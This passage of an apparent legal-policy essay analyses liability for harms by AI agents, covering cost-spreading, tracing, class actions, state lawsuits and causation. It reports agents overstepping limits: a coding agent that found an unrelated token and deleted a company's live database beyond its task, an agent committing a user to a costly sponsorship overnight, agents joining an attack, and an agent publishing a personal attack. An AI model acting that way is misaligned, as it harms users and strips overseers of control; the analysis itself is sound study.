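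A law requiring gun owners to buy insurance would help less than it seems to, because someone who steals a gun will ignore it. But a gun shop that had to pay for harm done with guns stolen from it would spend more on locks. On this argument, when users can do far more harm than they can pay for, liability should fall on a company with enough money, usually the largest one involved. If users can pay, liability should instead fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, often the user.

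A developer can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. Suppose a million people run agents on its model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of harm. On average, ten accidents a year will cost a total of $10 million. If victims can always recover from the developer, it has to charge each customer another $10 a year. Customers who don't think their agents are worth the extra $10 will stop using them, as they should.

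If the law holds only deployers liable, and each has $200,000 and a one in four chance of being caught after an accident, each expects to pay an average of 50 cents a year. A liable developer would buy a $3 million safeguard that halved the number of accidents, because it would save the developer $5 million. If only the deployers are liable, the same safeguard would save all one million of them a total of $250,000, so they would have no financial reason to buy it.

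Charging every customer the same price does not reward careful deployers, but a developer could charge more for agents that can move money, or refuse to supply such agents to customers without insurance. The developer can also test and retrain the model, which a private deployer usually can't.

The matplotlib case supports this argument. MJ Rathbun's deployer shared what they said was the file defining the agent's personality. The file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. If the file is genuine and the agent acted on its own, then fairly ordinary instructions were enough to produce a personal attack. The model's developer is better placed to prevent that than thousands of hobbyists are.

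The case also shows that the argument can fail when the model is unknown. The AI Incident Database lists an "unknown large language model" as well as an unknown deployer. The deployer had used several models, so even if the law had made developers liable, Shambaugh would not have known which developer to sue.

### What developers can't supervise or charge for

A company that hosts a model can see the text an agent sends to it, but not the agent's tools, the computer the agent runs on or anything the deployer did to the text beforehand. A request to research a programmer's career looks much the same whether the result will be a job offer or a smear. Close monitoring would also intrude on the privacy of many harmless users. If developers had to pay for every harm, even harms they could do little to prevent, some would withdraw useful services from small customers because they could not recover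 the money from them. Large developers could absorb the risk more easily than small ones, so the market might also become more concentrated.

Upstream liability can still be useful. Under strict liability, a developer can compare the total damages it pays with the cost of better safeguards, without supervising each use. But the more the harm depends on choices the developer can't see, the more liability works like a tax on selling agents and the less it rewards making them safer.

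Open-weight developers have a harder problem because anyone can download the model for free. The developer may earn nothing from the person who later causes harm, and it has no price to raise. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it after release, and users may be able to remove the safeguards with some further training. Liability could still influence the decision to release the weights, which is the developer's last point of control. But it could also stop releases whose benefits exceed their harms, since the developer would pay for the harms and receive few of the benefits.

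The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make developers of the most powerful open-weight models strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable harm from later uses and modified versions. The bill applies only to catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion of property damage. It would not help someone who suffers $1 million of harm from a private person's AI agent.

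The Future of Life Institute says that AI developers also use their business contracts to disclaim responsibility and shift it to smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. It gives no examples of these contracts, so its claim is weak evidence of how common or severe such terms are.

A disclaimer can stop a deployer who has paid a victim from recovering the money from the developer. An indemnity can make the deployer reimburse a developer that a victim sues. Neither normally binds a victim who never signed the contract. Suppose the law makes a developer pay $1 million for harm caused by a deployer with $200,000. An indemnity could bankrupt the deployer, but the developer would still bear at least $800,000 and keep most of its incentive to prevent the harm. If the deployer had $1 million, the indemnity could shift the whole cost to the deployer.

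That would make sense where the deployer could have prevented the accident, for example by not giving the agent access to a bank account. It makes less sense where the fault lay in the model. The institute's bill would void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer of a frontier model, but again only for catastrophes.

### Making agents traceable

Several proposals from 2026 would make it easier to connect an agent to a person or company. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents. The standards would cover logs that nobody can secretly alter and a constantly updated inventory of each organisation's agents.

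Such records could help someone suing a company show which agent acted and what it did. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking new federal contracts to meet them. Someone running an agent on a laptop under a false name would have little reason to keep an inventory.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent without the deployer's cooperation. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body puts distinctive text, perhaps an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. It then asks companies that host models to search their logs for that text within a short period, and a match identifies the account behind the agent.

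A deployer who wants to hide could remove the reference number by rewriting everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the researchers use a combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and tone of a phone call, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job. In their tests, the reference number worked almost perfectly when the deployer was not trying to avoid detection, and the combination of features held up against attempts to evade it.

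MJ Rathbun would have been a good candidate for this method because it read comments on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work, and kept running for days after the attack. Its deployer switched between companies, but the method would still have produced a match if any of the hosted models had read the marked comment and its host had searched the right logs. The method doesn't work once an agent has stopped running, or for models on the deployer's own computer. The account it finds may also be in a false name.

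Even if every deployer could be found, some could not pay for all the harm they cause. If the person with $200,000 who causes $1 million of harm were certain to be held liable, instead of having a one in four chance, their expected payment would rise from $50,000 to $200,000, but the victim would still bear 80% of the loss. The victim would also still have to prove that the agent caused the harm and, under negligence, that the deployer was careless.

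Cheaper tracing of deployers could make some smaller claims worth bringing, but not the smallest. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. The reporter knew whose agent it was, and OpenAI could easily have paid, but no lawyer would take the case for a one-third fee of about $10.

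## Small losses spread over many people

Diffuse harm is large in total but small, or hard to identify, for each person who suffers it. An AI agent with millions of customers can cause it by making the same mistake millions of times. If the agent wrongly spends $30 belonging to each of 2 million people, they lose $60 million in all, but no lawyer would take one person's case over $30.

Harm can be diffuse in three ways. Victims may know exactly what they lost, but have lost too little to sue over, such as $30. An AI system may raise the risk of a serious injury, so that more people are injured but nobody can tell which of them would have been fine without it. Or it may damage something shared that nobody owns, such as trust in information. Combining claims in one lawsuit can solve the first problem, but it doesn't reveal which injured people the system harmed, and it doesn't help if the law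 gives nobody a claim.

### When each victim has lost $30

Suppose 2 million customers each lose $30, and bringing a claim costs $2,000. Nobody sensible would spend that much to recover $30, and if every customer sued separately, they would spend $4 billion to recover $60 million. In *Dispersed losses in tort law*, Weber and Faure (2015) doubt that a rational victim of such a small and widespread loss would sue alone.

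The company then has no financial reason to prevent the harm, however cheap prevention is. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives an example in which care costing a hundredth of the harm would be certain to prevent it, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. At that ratio, $600,000 of testing would save customers $60 million. If the customers had a reason to sue, the company would pay for the testing, which would prevent both the harm and the lawsuits.

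A class action can make it worthwhile for people with small losses to sue. One or a few victims sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which spreads the cost of the lawsuit across the group, as *The Class Action Rule* explains. If two million customers each lost $30 and the case cost $6 million, each customer's share of the cost would be $3. Many people never collect small payments, so class actions often compensate victims poorly, but they can still deter a company that has to pay the full $60 million.

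Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement came from a class action over books the company had downloaded from pirate sites. It came to about $3,000 a book, far less than a copyright lawsuit usually costs. The claims were fairly easy to combine because the company had done much the same thing with every book.

Claims about AI agents may be harder to combine, because agents adapt to their users and a single flaw in the model could lead to different mistakes for different users. Before an American court allows a class action for damages, it must normally find that the questions the victims have in common outweigh those that differ. If an agent adds the same $30 fee to every account, one trial can decide whether the fee was wrong. But if it buys different things for each person, the court may have to examine what each of them had authorised.

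Axios reports that patients have sued health insurers over AI systems that allegedly denied care their doctors had recommended. A court could decide for all the patients at once whether an insurer relied too heavily on its software, but whether a particular patient needed the treatment depends on that patient's health.

Companies can also block class actions with arbitration clauses, in which customers agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually one by one. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced such a clause against customers who had paid $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer quoted an earlier judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." Two years later, the Court enforced another clause even though proving a claim would cost more than the claim was worth.

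Some law firms have responded by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. Companies usually pay most of the arbitrators' fees. If the fee were $1,000 a case, 10,000 customers with $30 claims could cost a company $10 million in fees over a dispute worth $300,000.

An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. It could protect an AI company from customers whose money its agent wasted, but not from strangers whose accounts the agent broke into.

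### When nobody knows whom the system harmed

Suppose that 100 patients a year in one region have a dangerous reaction to a drug. Clinics start using an AI agent to renew prescriptions, and the number rises to 140 although nothing else has changed. The agent has caused 40 reactions, but all 140 patients have the same symptoms. Unless the clinics' records show which prescriptions the agent got wrong, the best estimate of each patient's chance of being one of its victims is the attributable share:

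**attributable share = excess cases ÷ all cases**

In this example, the agent caused 40 of the 140 reactions, or about 29%. A claimant has to show that the agent more likely than not caused their reaction, so none of the 140 patients can recover damages. If the agent had added 150 cases instead, its share would be 150 of 250, or 60%, and all 250 patients could recover full damages, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway. The share passes 50% only when the agent more than doubles the risk.

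The table assumes that each reaction costs the patient $100,000, that every patient sues, and that the company is liable for whatever the court finds its agent caused.

| Cases added to the usual 100 | Attributable share | Harm caused | Damages under the usual rule | Damages under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29% | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| 100 | 50% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
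| 101 | Just over 50% | $10.1 million | $20.1 million | $10.1 million |
| 150 | 60% | $15 million | $25 million | $15 million |

Under the usual rule, a company whose agent adds 150 cases can save $25 million by reducing them to 100. It saves nothing by reducing them further, even though the agent still injures 100 people a year.

Overpayment can also do harm. In Shavell's example, a polluting firm that has to pay for every cancer in its area, including those with other causes, might give up production that benefits society. If the prescription agent produced $20 million of value a year, it would be worth running despite $15 million of harm, but the company would lose money if it had to pay $25 million. Shavell thinks this problem matters less under negligence, because the company can avoid paying by taking reasonable care.

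The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, which is still pending, raises the same difficulty. The state alleges that ChatGPT has caused addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers and contributed to suicides and violence. Where somebody died, the chat logs may show what the chatbot told them, but a gradual loss of thinking skills leaves no such record. Some teenagers would also have struggled to concentrate even if they had never used ChatGPT.

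Proportional liability would pay every victim the share of their loss attributable to the company. Each of the 140 patients would receive about $28,600, and the company would pay $4 million, which equals the harm it caused. Rosenberg, in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, proposed this rule for makers of toxic products. He wanted courts to combine it with standard schedules of damages, and with class actions because trying each case separately would cost too much.

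The case for proportional liability is strongest when the same uncertainty recurs. In unrelated accidents, courts wrongly excuse some defendants and wrongly charge others, so the mistakes partly cancel out. When one company exposes thousands of people to the same risk, the mistakes all favor the same side. Proportional liability would also not be entirely new to the law. Courts usually declare one side the winner, but Pelled, in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, points to several doctrines that already reduce an award according to the probability that the claimant is right. Market-share liability, which divides damages among companies that sold the same product, rests on a similar idea.

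One objection is that the money goes to the wrong people. Of the $4 million, about $2.9 million would go to the 100 patients whom the agent never harmed, while its 40 victims would recover only 29% of their losses. This matters a great deal if the purpose of tort law is to make a wrongdoer repair the harm done to a particular person, but less if the main aim is to make the company careful. The 40 victims would still be better off than under the usual rule, which gives them nothing.

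Some critics object to holding a company liable to a particular person on statistics alone. But the usual rule also does this if it lets all 250 patients recover because of a 60% share. A court that rejected all statistical evidence would award the patients nothing in either case.

The practical problems are more serious for AI. Even if the risk stayed the same, the yearly number of reactions would typically vary by about 10 above or below 100. A rise to 140 would therefore stand out, but a rise to 110 might be due to chance. If every clinic adopted the agent in the same month, there would be no similar group of patients without it for comparison, and the developer might replace the model before anyone had a year of data.

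Small shares would also produce many claims worth very little. If the agent added one case to the usual 100, each of the 101 patients could claim about $990. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, so these claims would be wasteful even in a class action. Proportional liability therefore makes most sense when a common injury increases sharply and there are good records from before and after the increase. A legislature could exclude shares below some minimum.

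### When the loss belongs to nobody

Florida's attorney general also cites an international study that found errors in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. If such errors make people doubt accurate reporting, they harm even people who never use a chatbot. But courts don't award damages to readers for no longer knowing which news to believe.

The security of the internet is a shared good as well. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If 100,000 businesses each spent $5,000 on extra protection after the attack on Hugging Face, the total cost would be $500 million, even if nobody hacked any of them.

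Many American courts would reject negligence claims from businesses that lost only money, because they fear that one accident could lead to an unlimited number of claims. In 1997, part of a wall fell from a Manhattan office tower, and the city closed the surrounding streets. Nearby shops lost business and sued for negligence. New York's highest court rejected their claims in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001) because it saw no sensible way to separate the shops from everyone else who had lost money. Shops that lost sales because an AI agent disabled a payment network could face the same obstacle.

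The shops also sued for public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as the use of a road. A private person can normally sue for it only if their injury differs in kind from everyone else's. If an AI agent turned off a city's traffic lights, a driver who broke a leg in a crash could sue, but one who was only late could not. The Manhattan shops lost this claim too, because businesses throughout the area had suffered in the same way.

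*Modernizing Public Nuisance* (2001) traces this restriction to an English case of 1535 and argues that later lawyers misread it. The famous passage was a dissenting judge's hypothetical, and it fits better with a rule that lets people sue if they suffered more than others, even if they suffered in the same way. That rule would have helped the shops, but it would not help if the harm fell evenly on everyone, as a general loss of trust might.

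### When a state sues for everyone

A state attorney general can bring a public nuisance claim without showing special injury, and can enforce consumer protection laws without forming a class. Arbitration clauses that residents accepted do not bind the state. In principle, a state can therefore sue over all three kinds of diffuse harm.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 on ten counts, including public nuisance, negligence and deceptive practices. In September, the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Eight more states filed consumer protection suits in October, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that the company wants industry-wide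 policies.

California's suit is the most relevant to AI agents. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It asks for civil penalties and court orders to end the danger, neither of which requires it to work out what each member of the public lost.

Lawsuits by states can produce large payments. Levy reports that in August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also agreed to make Facebook and Instagram safer for children.

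But a penalty may be far larger or smaller than the harm. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. Suppose a company subject to such a law wrongly took $30 from each of 2 million customers, or $60 million in total. The maximum penalty would be $20 billion, more than 300 times the harm, if a court counted each customer as a separate violation, but only $10,000 if it counted the whole scheme as one. Judges can set a penalty below the maximum, but a company deciding how much to spend on preventing harm would find the amount hard to predict.

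Courts also disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. A California appeals court had taken a broader view in 2017, when it held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The Oklahoma court's objection applies more directly to Florida's claim, which concerns a product and its marketing, than to California's claim, which concerns how OpenAI runs its tests.

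Attorneys general have limited staff, and most must win elections, so they have good reason to favor cases about injured children or dramatic hacks over cases about a slow decline in trust. Florida's nuisance count focuses on health and safety, although the complaint describes chatbots' errors about the news at some length.

### Whether regulation would work better

Regulation can require precautions before anyone is harmed and doesn't depend on a victim bringing a claim. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares regulation with liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

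The clearest reason to regulate small, widespread losses is that the company responsible may never be sued. It is likely to escape a lawsuit over $30 losses if it can block class actions, and almost certain to escape one over damage to public trust unless a state sues. Ability to pay matters less, because a rich developer could easily pay $60 million, though a small deployer could not.

It is harder to judge whether differences in knowledge favour liability or regulation. AI companies usually know more about their models than regulators do, which would normally be a reason to prefer liability, because it lets the company choose the precautions. Liability also draws on what victims know about how they were harmed, but a patient cannot tell whether an AI agent caused a drug reaction, and a customer may never notice a missing $30. Companies don't always know what their agents have done either.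 According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. A regulator with the power to demand incident reports could find out more than victims or a court, but it would still have to decide which precautions to require.

Liability has an advantage over regulation in running costs because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators must also inspect careful companies. This advantage is large when accidents are rare, but it shrinks when a system causes small losses every day and each claim costs far more than it recovers.

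On these factors, regulation is clearly better for damage to shared goods. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets regulators fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content properly, as Axios notes, and nobody has to prove that a missing label cost them money. Regulation is also better for increases in risk too small to measure reliably afterward. The case for regulation is weaker for the customers who lost $30. If the law stopped companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, a class action could make the company pay for the whole loss without a regulator having to foresee the mistake.

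Shavell shows in his companion model, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about individual risks and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. A regulator could require clinics to test the prescription agent and record every change it makes. Those records might show which 40 patients it harmed, and each could then claim the full $100,000.

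## Tracing a harm through model, scaffold and tools

Suppose the prescription agent's records do identify the 40 patients it harmed. Each patient must still connect the injury to something a particular company did wrong. One company may have trained the model, another may have written the scaffold containing its instructions for renewing prescriptions, and a third may run the database that supplied the wrong dose, so each can blame the other two. A causation gap exists when a claimant must prove more about the cause of a harm than the available evidence can show.

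### Factual cause and legal cause

Courts usually test factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice for $50,000 and its scaffold has no spending limit. The missing limit is a factual cause if a reasonable limit would have stopped the payment. If a reasonable limit would have been $100,000, the payment would have gone through anyway, and the scaffold maker's carelessness did not cause the loss.

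The but-for test fails when a harm has several sufficient causes. Suppose agents from two unrelated companies flood a clinic's website with requests at the same moment, and either agent alone would have crashed it. Each company can truthfully say the site would have crashed without its agent, so neither counts as a cause under the test, although together they caused the crash. American courts generally treat both as causes in such a case, as they do when two fires merge and burn down a house.

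Missing safeguards can create a similar puzzle, and the law on them is less settled. Suppose a scaffold should have sent a warning when an agent began emptying an account but didn't, and the deployer had nobody reading warnings anyway. The scaffold's developer can say its failure made no difference because nobody would have read the warning, and the deployer can say the same because no warning was sent.

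For a deployer to be liable, a factual cause of the harm must also be a legal cause, which American lawyers call a proximate cause. Whether it is one depends mainly on whether harm of that kind was foreseeable and whether somebody else's later act intervened. If an agent leaks a customer's address and a burglar uses it, the burglary is an intervening act. The deployer may still be liable, because burglary is one of the dangers that make it careless to leak addresses.

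### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The next day, its founder described the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it came across a mismatch in its login details. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also be used to delete data. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds,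 and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact, and that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. One of Railway's engineers explained that it had separate disaster backups at another site (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). He also acknowledged that someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours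 to undo it, while a deletion through its API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once.

The table asks the but-for question of each layer.

| Layer | What could have been different | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Model (Anthropic) | The model asks a person what to do about the mismatch | No deletion |
| Scaffold (Cursor) | The scaffold blocks destructive commands until a person approves them | No deletion |
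| Access token (PocketOS and Railway) | The token works only in the test copy | Live data survives |
| Cloud provider (Railway) | The API waits 48 hours, as the website did | PocketOS can undo the deletion |
| Backups (Railway and PocketOS) | PocketOS can see a recent copy outside the volume | A short interruption |

Every layer passes the test for at least some of the harm. The law does not require a single cause, so PocketOS could in principle sue several companies, and other rules would divide the damages between them. But the test doesn't show which of them should pay at all, since PocketOS's own decision to use a coding agent also passes it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) calls this problem cause selection and points out that it arises before anyone has to prove anything.

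The answers in the table also depend on which alternative a court imagines. Railway offered several kinds of token, according to Abdelwahab, and PocketOS had one with the widest access. A token limited to the company's workspace would probably have permitted the same deletion, while one limited to the test copy would not. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab disagrees, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right about the options, PocketOS may have been careless in choosing a token, and Railway may have been careless in presenting the choice.

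A claimant in such a case may face three gaps. The evidence may not show which layer failed. It may show the failure but not whether the defendant's fault made a difference. Or it may show both, but the defendant may still be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result. In the PocketOS case, public accounts from both Crane and Railway made the first gap fairly small, but most victims will have to start from a log instead.

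### Finding the step that went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can read an agent's log and find the mistake. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the but-for test and chooses the earliest mistake when several qualify. The best method they tried identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

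The experts found the work hard too. Together they spent 84 hours labeling, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The tie-breaking rule has no equivalent in law, because a court need not blame the earliest mistake. At PocketOS, the earliest mistake might be the creation of the token, long before the agent began its task.

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces the error back through that map. On the same 184 failures, it found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time. On 300 text-based failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, it found the right step 80.3% of the time and the right agent in 85.4% of the cases that involved several agents.

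The higher scores are less relevant to a lawsuit than they look. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro's makers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept those in which the error changed the outcome. The cause of each failure is therefore reliably known, but each has only one planted cause, whereas PocketOS had at least five. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found clues in the collection that let a simple program match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing steps.

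Results on more realistic systems are weaker. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 55.2% of failures when software had assembled the team of agents, but in only 29.3% when people had built the system by hand. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, on long software tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time.

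The format of the log also matters. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive log entries by the same agent, the accuracy of an older model, Sonnet 4, rose from 21% to 48%, although the logs contained no new information. A company that hands over a disorganised log can therefore make the cause harder to find without withholding anything.

These methods could help a court decide which of two agents from different companies caused a harm. They are less useful for deciding between a model and a cloud provider, because they cover only the steps in the log. A token's permissions and a backup's location were set before the run began and may not appear in the log.

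The labels may also not identify causes at all. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from different points in failed runs and measured how often the agents then succeeded. The researchers then checked the steps that four leading AI models had marked as the first mistake. For 66% of those labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The newest models also reported mistakes in nearly all of the successful runs they read.

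Other evidence is more encouraging. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each failure independently. Their agreement was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. *CausalFlow* (2026) found that in a large share of failed runs, only one to three steps determined the wrong result.

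Agreement between readers doesn't prove they are right, and they can disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people may have different correct ways of doing a task in mind, and so blame different steps. A careful reader's account of a short run is probably good evidence, but for a long run, Shen and colleagues' results are a strong reason to want an experiment.

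### What logs and reruns can prove

A complete log can prove which command an agent sent, when it sent it and which token it used, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent sent it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a log cannot distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a saved point in the run, change one thing it had seen, and let it continue.

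The same caution applies to the agent's "confession", which Crane published. When he asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The list is useful evidence that its instructions contained those rules. But the model generated the explanation after the event, so the explanation is closer to another interpretation of the log than to a recollection of why the agent acted.

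Rerunning a system from a saved point may not reproduce what originally happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 points in a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one. To isolate the problem, they used a fixed set of actions instead of an AI model. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies restored from the same point always matched each other, so an expert who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was faithful.

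The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original. The earlier mismatches never changed the task's final result, so an imperfect replay may still show how a run would have ended. If a model runs on its developer's computers, exact replay may be impossible, and experts can then only compare how often each version fails.

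No single company is likely to hold all the evidence. In a case like PocketOS, it would probably be divided as follows.

| Holder | Likely evidence |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The exact model version, and the requests and answers for the account |
| Scaffold maker | The standing instructions, tool calls and approval settings |
| Deployer | Its own safety rules, the file containing the token, and the task it set |
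| Cloud provider | The token's permissions, the deletion request and the state of the backups |

A car rental business that lost a Saturday's trade would have none of this. It would need the companies' cooperation or a court order for disclosure, and an expert to interpret what they produced. Reruns also require the same model and scaffold, which may be unavailable by the time of a trial.

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that the log of the exchange between person and agent should be the main evidence. A court would look for the point where the agent went beyond its permitted task, instead of trying to explain every computation inside the model. That point is easy to find in the PocketOS case. The agent had permission to work on the test system, and it went beyond that task when it started looking for another token.

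Logs can also undermine a company's excuse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it following instructions (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). The PocketOS case differs somewhat, as Brinsa notes, because the agent broke its written rules. It still never exceeded the access people had given it.

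### Whether more care would have changed the outcome

Even if everyone agrees that a scaffold maker carelessly left out a safeguard, the agent might still have deleted the database with the safeguard in place. AI agents behave partly at random, so the same version can delete a database in one run and not in the next.

Suppose experts rerun the task 100 times with the careless version and 100 times with a careful one. The careless version deletes the data in 30 runs and the careful version in 20. The fault accounts for 10 of the 30 deletions, or a third. This is the same calculation as the attributable share for the patients, with the same result. The claimant loses if they must show that the fault more likely than not caused the deletion. To win, they would need the careful version to delete the data in fewer than 15 runs.

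The claimant could object that the careful version did not delete the data in 80 of 100 runs, so the data would probably have survived with proper care. But by this reasoning, even a nearly harmless fault would count as the probable cause of every deletion. If carelessness raised deletions only from 200 to 201 in 1,000 runs, the careful version would still leave the data intact 80% of the time. Most of the apparent benefit comes from running a random process again rather than from the extra care.

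Even if an expert reran the careful version with the same random numbers as on the day of the accident, the result would not settle what would have happened, because the same numbers can produce different words and actions under different instructions. The share of one third therefore depends on the assumption that care prevents some deletions and never causes one. This is reasonable for a simple safeguard, but less so for a new model that behaves differently throughout.

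A hundred runs of each version are also too few. With results of 30 and 20, the true difference could plausibly be from about minus 2 to 22 percentage points, so the fault might have had no effect. With 1,000 runs of each and the same rates, the range would narrow to between about 6 and 14 points. The claimant would still lose, despite having good evidence that carelessness causes deletions.

As with the prescription agent, the company would pay nothing for the extra harm, so it has little reason to fix the fault.

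Strict liability closes this gap if it makes a company pay for whatever its agent destroys. The court then compares the 30 deletions with the number that would have happened without the agent, which is presumably zero, so all 30 would count. A rule that requires the claimant to prove a defect is less helpful, because if the defect is the missing safeguard, the court again has to compare 30 deletions with 20.

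### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Yao thinks AI agents make the foreseeability requirement harder to apply. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in response to a new request, and a user cannot predict which tools an agent will choose or in what order. If courts required them to foresee these details, almost nobody would be liable.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can depend on how generally a court describes the event. Probably nobody could have predicted that an agent would respond to mismatched login details by deleting a storage volume with a token meant for web addresses. It was much easier to predict that a coding agent with a powerful token might delete something important. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's view that courts should use the more general description, because failures of this type are foreseeable even when a particular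 one is not.

On that view, foreseeability would be a fairly small obstacle in a case like PocketOS. Crane writes that in December 2025, a Cursor agent deleted files after its user had told it not to run anything, and that a Cursor team member acknowledged a serious bug. He also says Railway was promoting a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the PocketOS deletion. Both companies would find it hard to say they had never imagined an agent sending a destructive command.

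Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to a *New York Times* report that Yao summarises. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros. An agent seeking access to an expensive event may foreseeably offer to pay for it, but a user who asked only for a speaking slot or meetings might not expect it to agree to a contract overnight. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman had shared in or a route the agent chose without showing him.

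Yao accepts Lior's point but objects that it does not show how to divide fault between a developer and a user who could both foresee trouble. Yao is right, but this is a reason to add rules for dividing fault, not to demand more precise foresight.

Defendants may also argue that the agent's own decision was an intervening act. California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely because the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, or that the harm was unforeseeable.

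### How people choose among the causes

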